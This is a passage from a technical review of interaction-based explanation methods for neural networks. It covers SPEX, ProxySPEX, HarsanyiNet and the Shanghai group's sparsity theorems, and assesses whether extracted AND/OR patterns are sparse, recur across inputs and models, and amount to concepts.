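The main texts of the papers by Ren, Li and Zhang and their colleagues don't report how many patterns an untrained network has, so they don't establish how much of the sparsity comes from training. Li and Zhang trained networks on partly random labels, but they measured whether the patterns carried over to other inputs, not how many there were.

There is some reason to expect short lists from untrained networks too. Researchers who argue for sparsity sometimes cite a 2018 paper in which Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argue that a neural network's parameters, even when chosen at random, are more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. If this applies to masked scores, a short list may come partly from how networks are built.

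The papers also don't compare the fit with that of random functions, but this matters less because the calculation above shows that random scores would fit badly.

The most useful missing result is the R², for the networks in the August 2026 study, of a model that uses only single variables and pairs. No source reports it. With ten variables, this model has 55 effects (10 single variables and 45 pairs) and a constant, all chosen to match the scores as closely as possible.

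Such a model could do well even if the network relied on larger patterns. The table shows the model's best possible R² when the score consists of a single AND pattern and every masked state counts equally.

| Variables in the pattern | Single variables only | Single variables and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Single variables and pairs account for 86 per cent of a score that depends entirely on three variables appearing together. The figure would be higher for a real network if the rest of its score is simpler than this, as it may be. If the 55-term model reached 0.99 on the real networks, most of the 0.997 would come from their scores being nearly additive, and the larger patterns would add little. If it reached only 0.8, the case for larger patterns would be much stronger.

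Ren and colleagues compared their effects with a Shapley-Taylor index limited to pairs. That index divides up the score by a fixed rule instead of using the numbers that fit best, so its large errors don't show how well the best-fitting numbers would do.

### The cost of running every masked state

Each extra variable doubles the number of runs, from 1,024 for ten variables to 1,048,576 for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. At 100 runs a second, ten variables take about ten seconds, twenty take nearly three hours, thirty take about four months, and forty would take more than 300 years.

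Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from efficient. A film review has hundreds of words, so the full calculation is impossible unless the researcher merges the words into about ten phrases or studies only a few of the words.

If most effects are close to zero, a researcher may not need every score. But nobody knows in advance which effects are large, and a 1,000-word input has about 10^301 possible sets of words. Even a search limited to sets of three words would have to cover about 166 million.

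*Learning to Understand* (Kang et al., 2024) proposes a way to find AND effects from fewer runs, using a sparse version of the Möbius transform. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) states that this algorithm fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise. As an earlier section explained, irregularities of 0.05 in each score can become 1.6 in the AND effect of ten variables.

They therefore switched to parity terms, whose sign depends on whether an odd or even number of their variables is visible. When all 1,024 scores are available, a parity term's effect is the average of those scores after each is given a plus or minus sign. Averaging reduces noise, so irregularities of 0.05 shrink to less than 0.002, however many variables the term contains.

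### SPEX sorts the effects into buckets

SPEX chooses its masked states so that many possible terms share one measurement. Suppose an input has three words, and the researcher always hides or shows words 1 and 3 together, which leaves four masked states instead of eight. The parity terms {1} and {3} change sign together, so the researcher can recover only the sum of their effects from the scores. The eight possible terms fall into four buckets of two.

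To find out which term produces a bucket's total, the researcher repeats the runs with word 1 hidden where it was visible and visible where it was hidden. This reverses the sign of every term that contains word 1. Suppose the total for {1} and {3} was 3. If it becomes −3, the whole effect comes from {1}. If it stays at 3, the whole effect comes from {3}. If it becomes −1, {1} has an effect of 2 and {3} has an effect of 1.

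With 1,000 words, each bucket contains an enormous number of possible terms. But if only a few hundred terms overall are large, many buckets will contain just one large term, and the changes of sign will identify its words. Switching each word separately would take 1,000 sets of runs. SPEX instead switches groups of words chosen with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged digital messages. This takes about 50 sets and still works when the smaller terms in the bucket disturb some of the signs.

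The algorithm sorts the terms into buckets in three different ways. When it identifies a term in one sorting, it subtracts that term's effect from the buckets in the other two. Some buckets that had two large terms now have one, so it can identify more terms. It repeats this until it finds no new ones.

With the researchers' settings, the number of runs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n), where n is the number of input variables and 5 is roughly the largest number of variables in a term. For 1,000 words this is about 38,000 runs, which is far fewer than 2^1000 but still a lot of computation for a large model.

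Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words, and on two sets of questions about longer texts. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions. To check the results, they predicted the scores of 10,000 new random masked states for each input. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the scores up to about 20 per cent better than methods that give each variable one number.

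On short inputs, the SPEX paper also compares SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf indices, which fit AND effects up to a chosen size as closely as possible to the masked scores. This is close to the comparison missing from the Shanghai papers. SPEX was more accurate, but Faith-Banzhaf fits that allowed larger sets came close. These fits have to list every set up to the chosen size, so their running time grows very quickly with the length of the input.

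The paper reports that only about 10^−100 per cent of the possible terms in its lists are non-zero. This figure mostly reflects the number of possible terms. An algorithm that makes tens of thousands of measurements can return only a tiny fraction of 10^100 terms, whatever the network does. The accuracy on new masked states is much better evidence of sparsity.

In one case, human annotators had marked which three of a text's 128 sentences were needed to answer a question. SPEX identified the same three as the strongest set of that size.

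SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so Kang and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, a commercial model. They gave the model a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two appearances of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model away from the right answer. They suggest that it may be relying too much on the familiar puzzle. That is plausible, but one list of words for one prompt can't rule out other explanations.

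### ProxySPEX trains a cheaper model to imitate the network

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), most of whom had also worked on SPEX, cut the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a parity term with several variables is large, the terms for smaller subsets of those variables are usually large too.

To measure nesting, the researchers removed one variable from each of the strongest terms and checked how often the remaining term was also on the list of strongest terms. For their film reviews and image captions, it was there more than 80 per cent of the time. Single-variable terms partly inflate this figure, because they pass whenever the constant is on the list. But the researchers still found strong nesting with a stricter test, which requires every smaller set of a term's variables to be on the list.

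ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Hide each variable with a probability of one half, run the network, and record the score. Repeat this several thousand times.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the score from which variables are visible. Each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the parity terms of the trees exactly, and keep the strongest.
4. Refit the effects of these terms to the recorded scores, if this improves the predictions.

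A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. *SPEX* uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. In a fictional tree for this sentence, the score is 0 if "fails" is hidden. If "fails" is visible, the score is 2 when "never" is visible and −2 when it is hidden. This tree has two parity terms, {never} with an effect of 1 and {never, fails} with an effect of −1. It also has two AND patterns, {fails} with an effect of −2 and {never, fails} with an effect of 4.

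Trees suit nested effects because they add variables one at a time. They do worse when a large set of variables matters but none of its subsets do. One simulation used scores built from ten random parity terms of five variables each, with no smaller terms, and the trees had difficulty learning them.

The researchers tested four tasks, with 20 to 50 inputs each. The reviews and one set of questions had 256 to 512 words, another set of questions had 64 to 128 sentences, and the pictures with captions had 60 to 85 words and image patches. For 512 words, they used about 9,000 to 37,000 runs. ProxySPEX reproduced the scores of new masked states roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than the best-fitting list of single variables.

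About 200 parity terms were enough to match the accuracy of the trees' much longer lists, for both the reviews and the captions. This doesn't mean that 200 terms reproduced the network's scores almost perfectly, because the shortened list also misses whatever the trees miss.

The variables can also be parts of the model or training examples. Butler and colleagues used 96 attention heads, components inside a Llama model that move information between tokens, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with some heads switched off. They ran 5,000 random combinations, which took about two and a half hours. Using the resulting list of patterns, they could remove heads with less loss of accuracy than with a list of single heads. In another experiment, the variables were the 50,000 training images of an image classifier, and the scores came from 300,000 classifiers that other researchers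 had already trained on different halves of the images.

### Networks built to show their effects

Another way to avoid the full calculation is to design the network so that it computes the effects as it runs. *HarsanyiNet* (2023), from the Shanghai group, proposes such a design. Each hidden unit is active only if all the units that feed into it are active, so it acts as an AND pattern over the input variables it depends on. The output adds up the contributions of these units, so a single run gives the effects of the patterns and exact Shapley values.

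HarsanyiNet computes interactions exactly, whereas SPEX and ProxySPEX estimate them. But it works only for networks built with its architecture, so it can't explain an existing language model. It also can't provide independent evidence of sparsity, because its design limits the number of patterns to the number of units.

### Few patterns in which vocabulary?

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from researchers outside Shanghai, support the claim of sparsity. Neither method works on every function, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the scores don't have a sparse structure. In the tests on nesting, SPEX reached an R² above 0.9 on film reviews of hundreds of words. A few hundred terms can therefore capture most of the variation in the scores for some long inputs, which the Shanghai counts for ten variables couldn't have shown.

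However, the support is for short lists of parity terms, which aren't the same as short lists of AND and OR patterns. One parity term of five variables converts to 31 AND patterns and a constant, and the largest AND effect is 32 times the parity effect. Two hundred such terms with little overlap could become about 6,000 AND patterns. The conversion also multiplies any error in a parity effect by up to 32.

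Part of the result does carry over. If no parity term has more than five variables, then no AND pattern does either. AND and OR patterns would also produce the kind of nesting that Butler and colleagues found. For example, an AND pattern of three variables corresponds to seven parity terms of equal strength, one for each set of one, two or three of its variables. However, many other functions have nested terms too.

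Neither method gives good evidence about large patterns. SPEX's settings limit it to patterns of up to about five variables, and the trees in ProxySPEX tend to miss a large pattern unless subsets of its variables matter too. A network could rely on a combination of twelve words without either method finding it.

The random masked states also differ from the text that a person would want explained. If an input has 500 words and each has an even chance of being hidden, almost every masked state shows between 215 and 285 words. An R² measured on these states therefore applies to texts with about half their words missing. Butler and colleagues partly address this with another test, which removes from the complete input the variables that their list ranks as most influential. This changed the network's output more than removing variables chosen from a list of single-variable effects. The result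 shows that joint effects help to predict the network's behaviour on the complete text, but it does not show that the list accounts for most of the network's score.

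## Why would a trained network rely on few patterns?

Counting salient patterns doesn't explain why there are so few. Ren, Gao and colleagues offered an explanation in a theorem they presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They derive a limit on the number of salient AND patterns from how a network's average score changes as more of the input becomes visible. They conclude that the number is small because of the task, not the network's architecture.

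### Three assumptions about the score

For each number m, the theorem uses the average score of all masked states with exactly m visible variables. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the score with everything hidden from every score. For the fictional scores of "take it easy", the average is 0.2 with one word visible, 0.43 with two and 2.0 with all three.

The first assumption is that no pattern has more than M variables, where M is smaller than the number of input variables, n. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that hiding any one variable in a 100-variable AND pattern would make the whole pattern vanish. They think such a fragile pattern is usually a result of overfitting, where the network learns a detail of the training examples that doesn't carry over to new ones.

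The second assumption is that the average never falls as more variables become visible. Individual words may lower the score, but the researchers expect a well-trained classifier to be more confident, on average, when it sees more. They illustrate this with a formula of five variables, two of them irrelevant, whose average rises with each variable revealed. But every effect in that formula is positive, so its average couldn't have fallen.

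The third assumption limits how quickly the average falls as variables disappear:

average with m′ visible ≥ (m′/m)^p × average with m visible, whenever m′ is smaller than m

Hiding half of the variables leaves at least half of the average score if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2. A small p means the network still works well on partly hidden inputs, as a useful image classifier must when one object blocks the view of another.

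Even if these assumptions are enough to produce a short list of patterns, they aren't necessary for one. If {take, it, easy} were the only pattern, the average score with one word visible would be zero, which no value of p allows when the full score is positive. The same is true of any score whose only pattern is an AND pattern of two or more variables.

### From averages to a number of patterns

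An AND pattern of k variables counts in a share C(m,k)/C(n,k) of the masked states with m visible variables, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The average score is therefore:

average with m visible = the sum over k of A(k) · C(m,k)/C(n,k)

Here A(k) is the total of all effects of order k. For "take it easy", the totals are 0.6 for single words, 0.1 for pairs and 1.3 for the full phrase. Each word appears in two thirds of the two-word states and each pair in one third, so the average with two words visible is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.43.

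The second and third assumptions keep each average between zero and m^p times the average with one variable visible. This also limits the totals behind the averages. Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that no order's total exceeds roughly n^(p+δ) times the average with one variable visible, where δ (delta) is a correction that depends on the totals.

A small total can still come from many patterns, because a thousand effects of +1 and a thousand of −1 add up to zero. The researchers measure this cancellation with a factor η (eta), the total of an order's effects divided by the total of their absolute values. If an order has the effects 3 and −2, its total is 1, its absolute total is 5, and η is 0.2. Dividing the total by η gives the absolute total again.

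Each salient pattern has an absolute effect of at least τ (tau), the threshold. The number of salient patterns in an order therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute effects divided by τ. Putting the steps together gives:

number of salient patterns of order k ≤ about n^(p+δ) × (average with one variable visible) / (τ|η|)

If p is 1.2 and nothing else changes, going from 10 variables to 20 multiplies this limit by about 2.3, while the number of possible patterns grows about a thousandfold.

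The last step is weak because the theorem doesn't derive η. Calculating η requires all the effects of that order, and a researcher who had them could simply count the salient ones. Ren, Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that their theory guarantees sparsity "without a need of actually computing the interactions". A researcher can check the second and third assumptions without computing the interactions, by sampling some masked states of each size, but can't get η from the averages over those states.

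### The correction δ can be large

The assumptions don't keep δ small either. The averages can be modest even when the effects are very large, because large positive totals in some orders can offset large negative totals in others. In the proof, the bound on δ is calculated by dividing by a weighted sum of numbers that represent the order totals, and this sum can be very close to zero, though never exactly zero.

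Suppose an image has ten patches, and a network's score is 1 if at least one of the first nine is visible and 0 otherwise. The tenth patch never affects the score, so no pattern contains all ten patches and the first assumption holds with M = 9. The average score is 0.9 with one patch visible and 1 with two or more, so it never falls as more patches become visible, and a p of 0.16 is enough for the third assumption. The non-zero effects within each order have the same sign, so they don't cancel each other. Yet this score has 511 AND patterns, each with an effect of 1 or −1.

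The example is consistent with the theorem because δ is about 2 here, which makes the limit about 100 times as high. With τ at 0.05, the limit is 2,520 salient patterns of four patches, but only 210 such sets exist. A single OR pattern would describe the whole rule, but the theorem is about AND patterns. For those, the three assumptions don't guarantee a short list, even when p is small and there is no cancellation within an order.

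### Checks on three language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the assumptions on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, language models with 1.3 or 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 texts from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each model read at least the first 30 words of a paragraph, and the inference score was the log odds of the next meaningful word. Ten of the words were input variables, and the rest stayed visible. A pattern was salient if its effect was more than 5 per cent of the largest effect for that input.

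| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that meet the second assumption | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient patterns, inputs that meet it | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Salient patterns, inputs that don't | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |
| Salient patterns of up to nine words | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
| Limit from the theorem | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

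The percentages in the first row are probably too high for ordinary text. The researchers discarded texts for which the model predicted a word like "the", as well as texts where showing all ten words raised the score by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. The score threshold removes every text whose score falls when all ten words are shown, and such texts can't meet the second assumption.

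Ren, Gao and colleagues describe p as around 0.9 to 1.5 across inputs. Its standard deviation is 0.42 for LLaMA-7B and 0.39 for Aquila-7B, so some inputs must fall outside that range. When p is at its average of 1.18, hiding half of the words leaves at least 44 per cent of the average score, so these models cope fairly well with missing words.

The first assumption hardly restricts anything in this test. The researchers set M to 9, so with ten words it excludes only one of the 1,023 possible patterns, the one containing all ten. Even that pattern wasn't always negligible, since leaving it out lowers the average count of salient patterns for OPT-1.3B from 29.06 to 28.73. If both averages cover the same inputs, as their almost identical standard deviations suggest, the ten-word pattern was salient in about a third of them.

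The limits in the last row are about six or seven times the real counts and well below the 1,024 possible sets. The real counts could not have exceeded these limits, even for a network that broke every assumption. By the definition of η, the limit equals the sum of the absolute effects divided by the threshold, and no list can have more salient patterns than that. The limit is still a useful measure of how concentrated the effects are. With a threshold of 5 per cent of the largest effect, a limit of 198 means that the absolute effects add up to about ten times the largest one.

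The inputs that don't meet the second assumption are the best evidence on whether the theorem explains sparsity. In all three models, they had more salient patterns than the other inputs, as the theorem would lead us to expect. But they still had only 43 to 80, or 4 to 8 per cent of the possible sets. The theorem doesn't apply to these inputs, so something else must limit their salient patterns, and it could be doing the same for the other inputs.

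These tests also all use ten words, but the theorem is mainly about how the number of patterns grows with the number of variables. Repeating the counts on the same texts with 8, 10, 12 and 14 words would show whether the growth is close to n^1.18.

### Five exceptions

Ren, Gao and colleagues list five kinds of score that may have long lists of AND patterns.

Random noise in the scores gives non-zero effects to patterns of every order. The researchers remove this noise before counting patterns, using the search described earlier. Here, the search could change each score by up to 4 per cent of the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. The counts in the table therefore come from slightly adjusted scores.

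Another exception is parity, the odd-or-even rule from an earlier section, which breaks the second assumption because its average goes up and down. The researchers dismiss this case as untypical of classification because it contains "no inference patterns", but that is true only if "patterns" means AND patterns.

They also mention OR rules with many variables, such as recognising the sky because at least one of many patches is blue. They suggest treating the whole rule as a single concept and removing it from the score before looking for AND patterns. They think such rules break the first assumption, but a rule does so only if it covers more than M variables. The nine-patch rule above doesn't break it when M is 9.

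Periodic functions, such as the sine of the sum of the visible inputs, break the first two assumptions. If each input adds a quarter of a cycle, the score is 1 with one input visible, 0 with two and −1 with three. The effects are 1 for each single input, −2 for each pair and 2 for each triple.

The last exception covers tasks that depend on every part of the input, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an odd number of 1s. The researchers trained a small network on 1,000 random strings of ten digits until it classified all of them correctly, and found values of p between 9.9 and 19.7. Since 10^9.9 is about eight billion, the theorem sets no useful limit here. The researchers don't report how many salient patterns this network had, which would have been a good test of whether breaking the assumptions leads to a large number of them.

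Counting 1s is similar to more useful tasks that require exact answers. A missing bracket anywhere in a program can stop it from running, and changing any digit of a number changes its sum with another. People use language models for both programming and arithmetic, and results from Wikipedia sentences may not carry over to these tasks.

### A newer version with two conditions

In their August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues drop the maximum order, the power p and the correction δ, and include OR patterns. They scale the scores so that the score is 0 with everything hidden and below 1 with everything visible. They then require two things of the averages:

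- Monotonicity: the average rises with each additional visible variable.
- Smoothness: the gain from one more variable changes by at most C/n from one step to the next, where C is a constant.

If C is 0, the averages must lie on a straight line. With ten variables, a C of 10 would exclude nothing. The researchers chose a range for C that matches the values they measured in real networks.

Their limit on the number of salient patterns is:

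U = M/(ηε)

Here ε (epsilon) is both the threshold for a salient pattern and the error allowed on each masked state. Each order has one total for its AND effects and one for its OR effects. M, which earlier meant the maximum order, is now the smallest sum of absolute values that any set of such totals can have while reproducing all the averages to within ε. The factor η now covers all orders at once and equals the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

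Allowing a small error can make a list much shorter. Suppose a score depends only on how many of ten words are visible:

| Number of words | Score with that many visible | AND effect of each set of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | −6 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 11 |
| 7 | 7.2 | −18 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 25 |
| 9 | 9.2 | −25 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0 |

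This score meets all three assumptions of the 2024 theorem, with M = 9 and p = 1.46, yet all 1,022 patterns of one to nine words have non-zero effects. But the score is always within 0.2 of the number of visible words. If scores may be wrong by up to 2 per cent of the full score, which is 0.2 here, ten single-word patterns, each with an effect of 1, are enough to approximate them all. The new limit is an improvement because it takes this allowed error into account.

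The explanation still depends on a measured η. Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, with η above 0.1 for more than 96.6 per cent of the language inputs and 86.9 per cent of the images. If all the effects of ten variables had the same size and random signs, η would typically be about 0.07, so the effects in real networks cancel less than random ones would. But when there are few patterns, there are few effects to cancel, and if each order had only one pattern, η would be exactly 1. A fairly high η may therefore be a result of sparsity, in which case it can't also explain the sparsity.

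The researchers estimated M by simulation. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that meet both conditions and calculated M for each sequence. They report 95th percentiles of at most 7.8 for one group of settings and 108.5 for another, and compare these with the 2^(n+1) possible effects. One caption calls M the "theoretical upper bound", although its values come from simulation.

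But the upper bound is U, which is much larger. If η is 0.376 and ε is 0.02, dividing by ηε multiplies M by about 133. With an M of 7.8, the bound is about 1,040 salient patterns, half of the 2,048 possible effects for ten variables. The lowest possible M for an input with a full score close to 1 is about 0.98, which still gives a bound of 130. Both bounds are higher than any average count the researchers reported, so they are too loose to explain why so few patterns were salient.

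The formula also seems to have a gap in how it combines M and η. M is the smallest sum among all sets of order totals that fit the averages, while η is measured on the list that the researcher extracts from a network. That list also fits the averages, so its order totals add up to at least M, and possibly much more. If they add up to more, M/(ηε) is lower than the limit that follows from the list's total strength. The argument therefore still needs to show that the extracted list's sum is close to M.

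The simulated sequences may not resemble those of real networks, and one in twenty has an M at or above the reported percentile. The researchers could avoid both problems by calculating M from the averages they measured for each input. They report that both conditions hold for most of the tested inputs, so this calculation would cover most of their data.

Neither version explains what training contributes. Even a weighted sum with random weights has averages that lie on a straight line, so it meets the smoothness condition. It also meets the monotonicity condition if its full score is higher than its score with everything hidden.

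## Are the patterns concepts?

An exact split doesn't show that a network has learned the patterns in it, and Li and Zhang don't prove that it has. They reason that a learned concept would recur in other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and would usually push the score in the same direction. They tested these predictions on classifiers for tabular data, pictures and 3D objects.

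### Do the same patterns recur in other inputs?

To test whether patterns recur, Li and Zhang took inputs from one class, such as motorbikes, and listed each input's salient patterns, defined here as those with effects above 10 per cent of the input's largest effect. They counted how many inputs each pattern was salient in and put the most common patterns in a "dictionary". They then measured each input's coverage, the share of its salient patterns that are in the dictionary, and averaged this over the inputs. If an input has 20 salient patterns and 15 are in the dictionary, its coverage is 75 per cent.

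Dictionaries of 30 to 100 patterns usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent. This is less impressive when few patterns are possible. The wifi data allows only 127 non-empty AND patterns, so a randomly chosen dictionary would cover 24 per cent on average with 30 patterns and 79 per cent with 100.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 50 faces with glasses and 100 motorbikes, each divided into nine parts, and counted both AND and OR patterns. Nine parts give 511 patterns of each kind, or 1,022 in total, so a random dictionary of 100 patterns would cover about 10 per cent.

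That chance level is slightly too low, because the researchers choose the dictionary's patterns for being common in the same inputs they then test, and some patterns would be more common than others by luck. If each input had 50 salient patterns chosen at random, the 100 most common patterns would cover about 22 per cent for the faces and 18 per cent for the motorbikes.

| | Faces | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|
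| Measured coverage | 83.0% | 68.7% |
| Random dictionary | 10% | 10% |
| Most common patterns, if every input's patterns were random | 22% | 18% |

The measured coverage is far above both chance levels, so luck can't explain it, but the size of the patterns might explain part of it. Only 90 of the 1,022 patterns have one or two parts, so a dictionary of 100 can hold them all. If a network's salient patterns were all single parts and pairs, that dictionary would cover 100 per cent of them, even if different faces had no pairs in common. Reporting coverage separately for patterns of three or more parts would show whether the network reuses particular combinations.

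Coverage also doesn't measure the direction of an effect, so a pattern that adds 2 to the score for one face and subtracts 2 for another counts as having transferred.

### Does a pattern push in the same direction each time?

Li and Zhang separately measure how consistently a pattern pushes the output score in the same direction. For each pattern, they take the inputs from one class, keep those where the pattern is salient, and count how often it raises the score and how often it lowers it. The larger count divided by the total is the pattern's consistency. If a pattern raises the score in 16 inputs and lowers it in 4, its consistency is 0.8. They average this over all patterns, giving more weight to common ones, and find that the average is usually above 0.8.

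Consistency can't be lower than 0.5, and it is higher than that by chance when a pattern is salient in few inputs. If signs were random, the expected consistency would be 1 for a pattern salient in one input, 0.75 for two inputs and 0.62 for ten. Giving common patterns more weight reduces this problem, so an average above 0.8 probably reflects a real regularity.

Despite its name, the "discrimination power" measure doesn't show whether a pattern helps to tell classes apart, because it tests only one class at a time. Suppose the nose and mouth together raised the score for "wearing glasses" by the same amount in every face, with or without glasses. The pattern would have a perfect consistency of 1 but would be useless for finding glasses. To measure discrimination, researchers would need to compare a pattern's effects on a class's score in inputs that belong to the class with its effects in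 inputs that don't.

### Do networks trained for the same task share patterns?

To compare networks, Li and Zhang gave pairs of networks the same input and calculated what share of the first network's salient patterns were also salient in the second. Some pairs had the same architecture but different random starting values, and others had different architectures. They kept the second network's salience threshold at 5 per cent of its largest effect and raised the first network's from 5 to 30 per cent, which increased the shared proportion from about 0.5 to 0.95. The strongest patterns in one network are therefore very likely to be at least fairly strong in another.

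For comparison, they drew as many random sets of variables as each network had salient patterns, and these usually overlapped by less than 0.05. This baseline is too low if salient patterns tend to be small. If two networks each had 20 salient patterns, picked at random from the 45 possible single parts and pairs of a nine-part object, they would share 44 per cent by chance, while two groups of 20 random sets of any size would share only 4 per cent. A fairer comparison would use random sets with the same sizes as the real patterns. Small pattern size is still unlikely to account for the agreement among the strongest patterns, because 44 per cent is well below 95 per cent.

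### When the patterns stop recurring

Li and Zhang also looked for cases where their tests would fail. In the wifi data, where a network uses signal strengths to predict which room a device is in, they gave some training examples random labels. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising that example, so it should learn fewer patterns that apply elsewhere. As the share of random labels increased, the dictionaries covered fewer of the salient patterns, and the effects became less consistent in direction.

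Adding noise to the inputs gave the same result. Each input became (1 − δ) times the original plus δ times random noise, so the two had equal weight at δ = 0.5. Coverage and consistency both fell as δ increased.

These failures are some of the best evidence that the effects are not only arithmetic. Every network in the experiments, including those trained on wrong labels, has an exact split. If the formula itself made patterns recur, they would recur equally well in all of the networks. How well they recur must therefore depend on what the network learned.

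The third case was a colour shortcut. The researchers changed a set of bird pictures so that every bird was blue and every background was red, then trained image classifiers to tell birds from backgrounds. The networks classified all of the changed pictures correctly, compared with about 96 per cent of the originals. Combinations of several parts accounted for a much smaller share of the salient patterns' strength in the changed pictures than in the originals.

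Li and Zhang describe this as a case in which the network doesn't learn symbolic concepts, but "blue" is a concept, and it is the one the network needed. The method can't identify it because a pattern lists which parts of the picture matter, not what the network responds to in them. For a network that detects blue, the method would give separate effects for {wing}, {head} and {tail}, and a reader would have to work out what those parts have in common.

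### Recurring patterns can still come from the arithmetic

The sum-and-square network from an earlier section shows that passing the tests doesn't settle whether patterns are concepts. If the network adds up ten inputs and squares the total, with baselines of 0, it has 10 single-variable patterns and 45 pairs, or 55 of the 1,023 possible AND patterns. If the inputs are always positive and of similar size, the same 55 patterns are salient every time and always have positive effects. Any other network that calculates the same function has the same patterns.

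Li and Zhang's tests can show that a pattern is a stable feature of how the score responds to masking, but not that the network has a concept for it. This network calculates only one intermediate number, the total, and the pairs appear because squaring a sum produces products of pairs. By the tests, it has still learned 55 concepts, because its patterns are sparse, recur in every input and every such network, and are perfectly consistent in direction.

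More generally, the effects depend only on the masked scores, so shared patterns show that networks respond similarly to masking, whatever happens inside them.

As a comparison, researchers could split the same scores into parity terms and measure how well those recur. If parity terms recurred as often as AND and OR patterns, transfer would give no reason to treat AND and OR patterns as the network's basic units. The case for AND and OR patterns would be stronger if they recurred much more often than parity terms.

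### Do language models agree on the same prompt?

The 2026 papers extend the comparison to language models. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Siyu Lou, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same prompt and split each model's score for the same next word into patterns. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. In each prompt, they treated ten meaningful words as variables and kept the other words visible. A pattern counted as shared if it was salient in both models, had the same type (AND or OR) in both, and affected both scores in the same direction.

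Most salient patterns weren't shared. Between 2 and 22 patterns were shared, and between 58 and 78 appeared in only one model. Both 2 + 78 and 22 + 58 equal 80, which suggests that each model's list had about 80 patterns. If so, 2.5 to 27.5 per cent were shared. Two random lists of 80 from the 2,046 possible patterns would have about three in common, and half of those would agree in direction. The lowest result is therefore close to chance, and the highest is far above it.

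The researchers emphasize a different number. They added up the shared effects and the unshared effects separately, ignored the sign of each total, and calculated the shared total as a proportion of the two combined. Shared patterns were stronger on average and mostly raised the score, while many of the unshared effects cancelled each other out. Between pairs of more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, the shared proportion was 60.99 to 77.46 per cent. The researchers write that more than two thirds of these models' scores come from shared patterns, though the lower end of their range is below two thirds.

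Adding up the effects before comparing them makes unshared patterns look less important than they may be. Suppose a model's shared effects total 2, and it has two unshared AND patterns with effects of 5 and −4. The unshared total is 1, so the shared proportion is 2/3, even though the unshared patterns have 9 of the 11 units of absolute strength. Hiding a word that appears only in the −4 pattern raises the score from 3 to 7. The researchers interpret this kind of cancellation as a sign of noise, but a model can also use real evidence for and against the same word.

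They also found that older or weaker models, such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B, agreed less with other models, and they suggest that advanced models converge on common patterns. Part of the difference could also arise because BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, so a next-word score isn't a natural measure of what they know. This doesn't explain the result for Falcon-7B, which does predict the next word. The newer models may also agree more because they probably learned from much of the same public text, and because some are related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, for example, is a LLaMA model with further training.

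Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They found that patterns of one or two words were shared most often. They drew no strong conclusion about patterns of eight to ten words because there were so few.

Both papers choose a next word that the two models give a high probability. The comparison requires using the same word for both models, but choosing a word this way also selects cases where their predictions agree. Researchers could learn more by comparing the models' patterns for a word that one model predicts and the other gives a low probability.

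### A search that rewards agreement

A more basic problem with these comparisons is that the AND-OR search can give very different lists of patterns for the same network, as Chen and colleagues found when they repeated the search. Before concluding that a pattern belongs to only one of two language models, researchers should check how often it disappears when they repeat the search on the same model.

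Suppose two identical networks add 1 to the score for each of two words. Because of the tie described earlier, a search on one network may give each word an effect of 1, while a search on the other gives 1 to the OR pattern of both words and 1 to their AND pattern. The networks would then appear to have no patterns in common.

The method in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* addresses this by searching for all the networks' lists together. It minimises this total, where each sum includes both AND and OR patterns:

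sum over all patterns of the largest absolute effect in any network + α × sum of all absolute effects in all networks

In the example, the first sum is 2 if both networks get the same list, because each of the list's two patterns counts once, and 4 if they get different lists. The joint search therefore chooses the same list for both, which is the right result for identical networks.

Without the second sum, a network could have many extra effects without penalty, as long as none was larger than another network's effect for the same pattern. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the search penalizes these extra effects. When Chen and colleagues increased α, the networks shared fewer patterns, while the lists stayed about equally sparse.

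To make the search easier, they also assume that well-trained networks divide their scores between AND and OR patterns in similar ways. Each network's division is a common part plus its own adjustment, which can't exceed half the average gap between the scores for the full input and the fully hidden input.

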